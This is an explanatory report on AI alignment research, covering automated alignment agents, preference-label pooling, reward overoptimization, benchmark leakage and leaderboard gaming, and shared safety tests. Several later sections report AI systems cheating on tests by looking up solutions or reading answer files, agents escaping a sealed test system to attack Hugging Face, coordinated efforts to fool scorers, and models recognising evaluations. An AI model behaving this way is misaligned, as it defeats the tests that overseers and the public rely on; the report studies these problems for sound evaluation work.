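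For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark it computed

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

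A model that went from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap. The program combined the improvements on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. It also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The agents were not allowed to write the training answers themselves, take them from a stronger model or use benchmark questions.

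On all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke the fault. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. On the seven faults the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closed 20%.

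That contest was uneven because each researcher got one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The cost may matter more than the ranking. An agent uses about $4 of model time an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs $960 plus the cost of the graphics processors. A university group could afford that even if it could never afford a labelling contract.

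Several findings suggest that the agents succeeded because they had open models and good measures, not because they had more labels. The typical training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten faults, methods with more data scored no better than methods with less. Power seeking was the one clear exception.

Chen and colleagues also reran the search on sycophancy with restrictions. When the agents could only fine-tune the model on example answers, they closed 6.0% of the gap using public datasets and 4.5% when they could build any data they liked. Allowing them to add a term that pulls the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions they reached 26.4%, mostly by also adjusting the model's internal activity, which requires having the model's weights. These were single runs on one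 small model, but the differences are large.

The choice of measures also mattered. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm at once and rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. The best version to pass scored 21.6. Another version scored 48.0 and looked far safer on nine of the ten kinds of harm, but partly because it refused harmless requests. Without the test for over-refusal, the agents would have ranked that version first, even though it was the worse assistant.

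These results don't make human feedback unnecessary. About 88% of the agents' methods used at least one dataset that others had already made public, and one that Chen and colleagues mention, BeaverTails, is a collection of human preferences about safety. The study didn't test whether giving the agents new human labels would help, so it can't show whether labels or measures help more. It also covers only faults that somebody had already defined and built tests for.

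In a trial on a much stronger model, Chen and colleagues gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some initial alignment training but not most of it. In 60 hours the agent raised the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released, using about 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2 over 1.4 million comparisons, but those projects were trying to improve models at nearly everything, so the comparison favors the agent. Still, the agent could change only the data, not the training method, which suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model considerably once someone can measure the behavior they are meant to change.

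Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier result of the same kind. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap between training on the weaker model's labels and training on correct labels. Measuring that gap required having the correct labels.

The agents posted every result, good or bad, to a common forum, which may have been part of what helped them. In a run without the forum, the five agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. Repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than that, so the effect could be chance. If the effect is real, companies might gain from sharing records of which training methods failed. These records take no extra work to produce, but hardly anyone publishes them.

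### Where human judgement is still in short supply

Most alignment research involves deciding which problems deserve attention and which proposals are likely to work, rather than raising a score on an existing benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make these judgments and found that they mostly can't.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

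Experts also found this hard. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time.

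Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of the others was clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question neatly, despite instructions not to.

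With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong fairly objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals. The labels also record what experts liked, not which projects would have succeeded. Still, agents built on a model that scores near chance at choosing between proposals did well on the ten faults, where a program could show them within the hour whether an idea had worked.

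It is unclear whether more labels of this sort would teach models to judge better. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some and not others, and the models' explanations suggest that they were learning which techniques particular researchers liked. A larger record might help more. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on research pitches in management, sorted into four levels of quality. The models averaged 31%, barely above chance. After fine-tuning on journals' publication decisions, models could make distinctions that neither the leading models nor human experts had managed. A journal's decision is only a proxy for good research, and management is very different from AI safety, but here records of human judgement added something that models didn't already have.

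Such records are expensive to make from scratch. The schedule in *TASTE* suggests that the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly one hour per pair in the benchmark. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, each pair would cost about $147, many times the price of an ordinary human comparison. Baig and colleagues share the benchmark and all the judgements with AI safety researchers who ask. Funders, fellowship programmes and the companies already make such decisions every month, and a pool could collect them without paying anyone to judge a proposal twice.

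## Whether one organization's feedback works for another's model

Preference labels go out of date even at the company that collected them, because training changes the model whose answers were labeled. Borrowed labels fit the borrower's model less well from the start, because they rate answers from another company's model.

Suppose company A's model often makes arithmetic errors, while company B's often invents references. A's labellers see many arithmetic errors and hardly any invented references, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to penalize the arithmetic errors. If B trains a reward model on A's labels, it will learn little about penalizing invented references. It may even give answers containing them high scores, because answers with references usually look better than answers without.

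*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward-model generalization gap, in which the reward model predicts preferences less well on the trained policy's answers than on the answers it learned from. Length is a common example. If labellers tended to choose the longer of two answers, the reward model may learn to score length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the labellers compared. A theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), separates two remedies. More labels improve the reward model's fit to the kind of answers already in the dataset, while labels on answers closer to the policy's own reduce the mismatch between the dataset and what the policy writes. Pooling data mostly adds more labels, so it may not reduce the mismatch.

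### A good reward model for the wrong policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how much harm the mismatch does. They wrote a test for reward models, which is now also a public leaderboard, using 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They then checked whether a high score predicts that a reward model will be useful.

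One organization's feedback does work for another's model in best-of-N sampling. In one study, Tülu 3 8B, before any preference training, generated 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning went differently. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

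| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B (9 runs) | Tülu, in some runs with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2 runs) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 runs) | Tülu, in some runs with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
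| Tülu 3 8B (3 runs) | Tülu, with labels deliberately flipped | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The last two columns average different tests, so they can't be compared with each other. The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers out of 16, but the policy learned little from them. When trained with the one that scored 72.9, the policy reached 54.5, about the same as with a reward model that was trained on flipped labels and scored 21.9. Among the nine matched reward models, one that scored 49.8 worked as well as one that scored 68.7, so a developer with a passable reward model would have gained nothing by borrowing a higher-scoring one.

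The gap remained when Malik and colleagues loosened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they used only one small policy, and they left out reward models whose tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, differed from the policy's. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the experiment shows that a reward model can fail on a close relative of the model it came from. The experiment didn't test policies from other families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, though there is little reason to expect a reward model to do better on them.

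### How hard a developer can push

A reward model can be good at picking the best of 16 answers but bad at training, probably because picking from 16 keeps the policy close to where it started, while reinforcement learning takes it much further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how true quality changes with that distance.

Measuring true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they made a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the large one's score. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

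- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the training penalty also called β.) Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

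With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the best-of-N formula peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. Picking from 16 already gives 0.90. With a worse reward model, where β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.5 when d is 1, or about six answers. A reward model that scores another company's policy inaccurately would probably have a larger β, so it could work well under light optimization but badly under heavy optimization. This is consistent with the results for the Llama-based reward models, although Malik and colleagues did not fit these curves.

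Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that above that number, more data raised the peak and reduced overoptimization. Repeating the same data four times did not help, while four times as much new data helped substantially. The penalty on distance from the starting model worked much like stopping early, in that it kept the policy from going past the peak but didn't raise the peak.

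These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 judging quality. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment on newer models to find out how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a small Qwen3 model, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The peak grew extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.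 For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

They also proved an upper limit on how much a policy can improve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is high, labels on one prompt are very informative about others. The formula gives a rough idea of how much pooling could help. Suppose ten companies pool 100,000 comparisons each, and K is large enough not to matter. The limit for each company rises by 9% if p is 1 and by 20% if p is 0.001. For a newcomer with only 10,000 comparisons, access to the same million raises the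 limit by 21% or 58%, respectively. Small developers therefore gain much more than large ones, so the large developers whose data the pool needs have less reason to contribute.

Even these figures rest on assumptions that favor pooling, namely that the labels follow one standard and that the comparisons are as relevant to the recipient's policy as its own would be. Aouad and colleagues sampled every answer from the model they were optimizing. They used best-of-N sampling and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

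### Pooling labels made under different instructions

Labels can also conflict because companies want their models to behave differently. For example, two companies might collect labels on a borderline question about toxins, where one answer refuses and the other helps. Company A's labellers, told to be cautious, might prefer the refusal 80% of the time, while Company B's, told to help unless the danger is clear, might prefer it 30% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of labels from each company, 55% would favour the refusal.

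Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of labellers who prefer the refusal. The last column shows how often a policy that initially refused half the time would refuse after the company trained it with a penalty strength of 0.1.

| Labels | Refusal preferred | Learned reward gap | Refusals after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 80% | 1.39 | Almost 100% |
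| Company B | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |
| Equal pool | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |

The pooled gap of 0.20 matches neither company's preferences. Training magnifies this small gap, and B ends up with a policy that refuses 88% of the time when most of its labellers wanted an answer. The result also depends on each company's share of the labels. If A supplies less than 40%, the pooled gap turns negative and A gets a model that usually helps. Adding more labels in the same proportions only makes the reward model's estimate of the pooled gap more precise.

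Real datasets conflict like this. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven of them, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, votes on Reddit posts and votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, took the difference between the two lists in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network represents each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

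Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. A feature often had one effect on Reddit and LMArena and the opposite effect in the other three datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets, a common practice, may train models on contradictory signals.

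The features only correlate with annotators' preferences, and some of the correlations are accidents of how a dataset was made. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The answers probably lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A company that borrowed the labels without noticing this could train a model to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

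### Where shared feedback does work

One company's labels can still be useful to another. Djuhera and colleagues trained eight open models from several families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five public preference datasets, using the same training settings. They scored the results on 14 benchmarks. The model's average score went up in 35 of the 40 combinations. The Tülu 3 pairs improved all eight models, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

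Careful selection improved on this. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to grade the prompts and a separate reward model to check the labels. In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. From all five they assembled UltraMix, a set of 190,000 pairs that is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and gave better results on all eight models. Their first attempt used stricter filters and made the models worse at following instructions and writing code than the unfiltered Tülu 3 data did. They fixed this partly by adding back examples with prompts of average quality.

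These results differ from those of Movva and colleagues mostly because the studies measured different things. The 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following precise instructions, where companies agree on what a good answer is. Movva and colleagues deliberately looked at questions where people disagree. So feedback about correctness seems to carry over to other models fairly well, while feedback about tone, opinions and borderline refusals carries over badly. This weakens the case for pooling, because correctness is also where developers have the cheapest substitutes for human labels, such as programs that check answers.

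Averages can also hide harmful pairs. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of each pair by checking whether training on it moves a model's parameters in the direction that would improve the model's predictions on other preference data. They found that a pair can help one model and harm another. The most useful third of the data had middling estimates, because pairs with low estimates were often noisy and pairs with high estimates led to overfitting. The exact calculation took ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a model with a billion parameters, so they devised an approximation that took five minutes. Models trained on the 50–64% of the data that it selected for them had win rates 13.58% higher on average than models trained on all of it. A pool should therefore keep its raw records so that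 each recipient can select the pairs that suit its own model.

The best way to repair doubtful labels depends on whether anyone knows what is wrong with them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four datasets. The most reliable one had six public reward models vote on each label and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with it. This raised the trained model's average score in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the score rose from 6.3 to 8.5, as judged by a reward model that took no part in the voting. Flipping the same labels instead of removing the pairs lowered it to 3.2. Many of the removed pairs that Yeh and Li looked at in another dataset had vague prompts or two poor answers, which flipping can't fix.

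Movva and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from flipping labels. Because they knew which standard the labels had violated, they could identify pairs in the LMArena data where voters had favoured unsafe content over a proper refusal, and they flipped up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, far below chance. A model trained on the changed data chose it in 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

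### Sharing the standard instead of the verdicts

One way to handle conflicting instructions is to record them. If every label in the toxin example came with its company's instructions, a developer could give the reward model those instructions along with the prompt and answer. The reward model could then learn a gap of 1.39 under A's instructions and −0.85 under B's, while still learning from both companies about everything they agree on.

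Knowing who the labellers are can help in the same way. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) argues that indiscriminate pooling presents particular people's views as universal, so it surveyed every participant. Movva and colleagues tested a small version of this idea on Community Alignment, which identifies its annotators by number. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most people preferred bullets, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on this from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%, a modest gain, but from a single formatting feature. None of these studies tested a reward model that takes a whole company's instructions as input, where the differences would be larger.

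Labelling instructions alone also don't show what a dataset measures. Labellers for PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to hold conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers differ in style and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differ more in substance, probably because PRISM used many models and Community Alignment asked a single model for diverse answers. A useful record would include how the answers were generated.

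Companies may resist publishing their instructions, but withholding them while sharing the labels offers limited protection, because a competitor with enough labels could reconstruct much of the standard used to produce them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) showed how to compress a set of preferences into written principles, and Movva and colleagues' method recovers over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

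A developer can avoid both problems by borrowing only the prompts. It generates answers with its own model, so they contain the mistakes that model makes, and has them judged under its own instructions. If AI judges are good enough, new labels cost so little that sharing old ones saves very little. Relabelling costs nearly as much as starting from scratch when the answers need human judges.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a successful reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model. In their experiments, combining the Tülu and Skywork data gave a more accurate reward model than either set alone, whichever base model they started from. But the combined data made no visible difference to the policy after reinforcement learning. In matched runs, policies scored 59.8 to 60.4 with the combined data and 59.5 to 60.7 with only the Tülu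 data.

### The same blind spots everywhere

Even if these problems were solved and one shared reward model worked well for every developer, its errors would carry over to all their models. If it overrated confident answers, for example, all the developers' assistants would become overconfident, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the problem.

Public feedback already seems to have such effects. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's labels penalize uncertainty, which agrees with earlier evidence that training on them makes models overconfident. Reward models also inherit preferences from the models they are built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models, and found that each reward model tended to rank the output of its own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. Differences between policies may not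 offer much protection. When Gao and colleagues optimized two policies of different sizes against the same reward model, both performed best at almost the same distance from their starting points and exploited the reward model to about the same extent. Both policies were from the GPT-3 family, so this is weak evidence about models from different companies.

Using several reward models is an obvious safeguard, and the success of Yeh and Li's six-way vote supports it. It works better when the models make different mistakes. If six models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least four are wrong only 1.7% of the time. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model. Public reward models may be closer to the second case, even though there are many of them. Skywork made seven of the 21 top scorers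 that Malik and colleagues list, and the Skywork data they used came from existing public datasets.

This is a reason to share reward models for checking rather than for training. A developer can use another company's reward model to flag doubtful labels or as a second check on a finished policy, and it is more useful for both if its errors differ from those of the developer's own model. Once everyone trains against it, policies learn to exploit its errors, and it becomes much less useful as a check.

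## Shared tests and how they lose their value

Sharing tests avoids one of the main problems with sharing feedback. A preference label judges answers that another company's model wrote, whereas a test mostly supplies questions for each model to answer. For example, a question that tends to make models invent references can be used to test any company's model. If two companies use the same questions and mark the answers in the same way, a customer or regulator can also compare their scores, which private tests don't allow.

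Publishing a test can ruin it. Preference data are meant for training, so a company that publishes its labels gives away an advantage, but the labels remain as useful as before. A test only works if models haven't prepared for it. The questions or answers may end up in a model's training data, or an AI agent may look them up during the test. Developers may tune their models to the style of the test without copying any of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

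### Two versions of RewardBench

When Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 published *RewardBench* (2024), there was hardly any public way to compare reward models. Each of its 2,985 prompts came with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model had to score the chosen one higher. Some pairs compared correct code with buggy code. Others tested whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. Many of the pairs came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two existing tests of language models.

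Seven months later, the test no longer identified the most useful reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse policy after training. They were also introducing a rival test with six times as many prompts, so they had some stake in the result.

Malik and colleagues rebuilt the test in 2025. About 70% of the new prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into chatbots, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. Twenty models wrote most of the answers. Some of the bad answers came from models told to make subtle factual errors, and others break a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter u. In a new group of questions, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, each question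 has several correct answers. A reward model may slightly prefer red to green, but it should prefer both to a wrong answer by a wider margin.

Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on the new version. The change of format could explain most of that drop, so it doesn't prove that developers had tuned to the old version. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any single bad answer 90% of the time scores 90% on the old version. On the new one, it usually has to rank the good answer above three bad answers, and if its errors are independent, it does so only 73% of the time (0.9³).

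The two sets of scores agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which suggests that some outside developers had tuned their models to the first version of the test.

Researchers already use the second version for development as well as testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 of the test's questions to develop guidance for AI judges, then tested the judges on the remaining 1,263. The split is legitimate because no question appears in both sets. The guidance could still reflect patterns peculiar to this test, such as the kinds of mistakes its bad answers tend to contain, and this would raise the judges' scores without making them better at judging.

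### Private rehearsals at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, type their own questions and vote between two models' answers, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. LMArena turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, and for some time journalists and AI companies treated the ranking as the standard one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,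 which competes on the leaderboard and had noticed that visitors rarely saw its model.

Choosing the best of many versions inflates the score because every score contains some luck. If a developer tests N versions and publishes the highest score, then on average

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

where s_k is the score of any one version. To see how much this matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

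LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It also says that the boost of around 100 points claimed by Singh and colleagues came from a simulation whose spread they chose. LMArena puts the real boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It adds that any developer may test privately if there is capacity.

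Both sides are partly right, because choosing the highest-scoring version favors both lucky scores and real differences. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points too good on average. New votes would remove that error but not a real difference between versions. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit of the leaderboard, but the version its visitors like best may not be the best for other users. In criticizing the company's first reply on social media, the software developer Simon Willison also objected that keeping the losing scores private hides how well a developer's models usually do.

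LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional when more than ten models had gone through private tests in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

The two sides also argued about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models account for 40.9%, a figure that includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Singh and colleagues estimate that those models received another 29.7%, which would bring the open total to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

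Access matters because the questions are good training material. A developer that serves its model through its own interface sees every question visitors send to it. One whose model runs on somebody else's servers often has to rely on public data or ask for a 20% share. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that imitates the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is only 500 questions marked by an AI judge. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain on the leaderboard, but the models still improved greatly on this test, with little benefit on other tasks.

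### Leaked answers and hidden questions

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, divides its prompts into a set that developers can practise on and a hidden set for official scores. A model trained on the practice prompts should do noticeably better on those than on the hidden ones, so the host can detect such training by comparing the two scores.

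AILuminate is another test that rivals built together. Contributors to *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) include people from NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind, Qualcomm, the research institute RAND and the European Commission's AI Office. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of an earlier version, released in 2024, had listed faults that would give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. The list grew into BenchRisk, a catalogue of ways tests fail, including some that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Developers could use it to check their private tests without revealing the questions.

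If the host of a test sends hidden questions to a company's servers, the company gets a copy of them with each official run, so they don't stay hidden for long. Chatbot Arena sends prompts to companies this way every day. The host has to get the company to promise not to keep the questions, run the model on the host's own machines, or write new questions for the next round.

Leaks have also become harder to prevent because many models can now search the web and run programs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public cybersecurity test. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from files on the testing system. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the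 cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

The American standards agency, NIST, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the test's designers didn't mean it to have. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench records it reviewed. Those records were older and had been collected for other purposes, so comparing that figure with the later one can't show how fast cheating has grown. A score means little unless somebody reads the record of how the model got it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses an AI monitor to read such records. Because the monitor misses some cases, UK AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums.

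In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their sealed system and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A pool of hidden tests would need to be secure against both the models taking them and the models' developers.

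Replacing the questions regularly helps with both leakage and tuning, but good questions are expensive. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to update a test, which keeps the old questions but reweights them so that the total score would rank models in the order that users prefer. Reward models stood in for the users. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with more than 70 billion parameters. With one reward model for helpfulness, the share of model pairs in the right order rose from 54% to 78%. With another, it rose from 48% to 62%, no better than using the single most relevant task.

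Reweighting doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers, because the questions stay the same. It also needs results from about 1,000 models on 5,000 questions, unless someone finds a way to choose the 20 or so most informative models in advance. Gutierrez and colleagues could do this work only because a public leaderboard had kept question-level results for thousands of models. Developers normally publish only the total score. Question-level results take no extra work to produce and would be useful to pool, though for hidden tests developers would have to leave out the questions.

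### Sharing a method instead of questions

Developers can also share software that runs or writes tests. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is an open framework for running and scoring evaluations, and anyone can use it with their own questions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is built on Inspect.

To use Petri, a researcher only has to describe a situation to explore. An AI agent, the auditor, then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the model tries to use. Petri scores and summarises the model's behaviour at the end. Anthropic says a researcher can test a new idea about a model with minutes of work. In the first trials, on 14 leading models, Petri found cases of deception. A companion tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

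The auditor writes a new conversation each time, so there is no answer key to steal, but no two models are tested in quite the same way. To get comparable scores, companies would have to agree on the situations, the auditor and the scoring, and use the same versions of each. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, makes this somewhat easier because researchers can now change the model under test without changing the auditor.

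A model may still recognise that the conversation is artificial. Anthropic explains that once a model knows it is being evaluated, a researcher can no longer see how it behaves in general. Keeping the questions secret does not help, since a question that nobody has seen can still look like a test question. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released three months after the original, added 70 situations and new measures to make the conversations more realistic. The third version introduced Dish, an add-on that runs tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

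These repairs show that Anthropic takes test recognition seriously, but not how much it distorts published scores. They are also easier for insiders to make, because a developer has the real instructions and software for its own products, while a university group or a rival often has to guess at them. Sharing those materials with outside testers might therefore do more to make tests realistic than sharing many more questions.

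Anthropic has also given up control of Petri, which it has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026. Competitors would have had reason to distrust a shared test that Anthropic could rewrite.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

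In a joint evaluation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public interface, and both companies turned off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

| | Tests by OpenAI | Tests by Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
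| Models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Behaviour tested | Obeying the right instructions when they conflict, resisting jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming | Sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping with misuse, undermining oversight |
| Main results | Claude did well on conflicting instructions and less well on jailbreaks, and declined up to 70% of questions in the hallucination tests | o3 held up well; GPT-4.1 was more willing to help with misuse |

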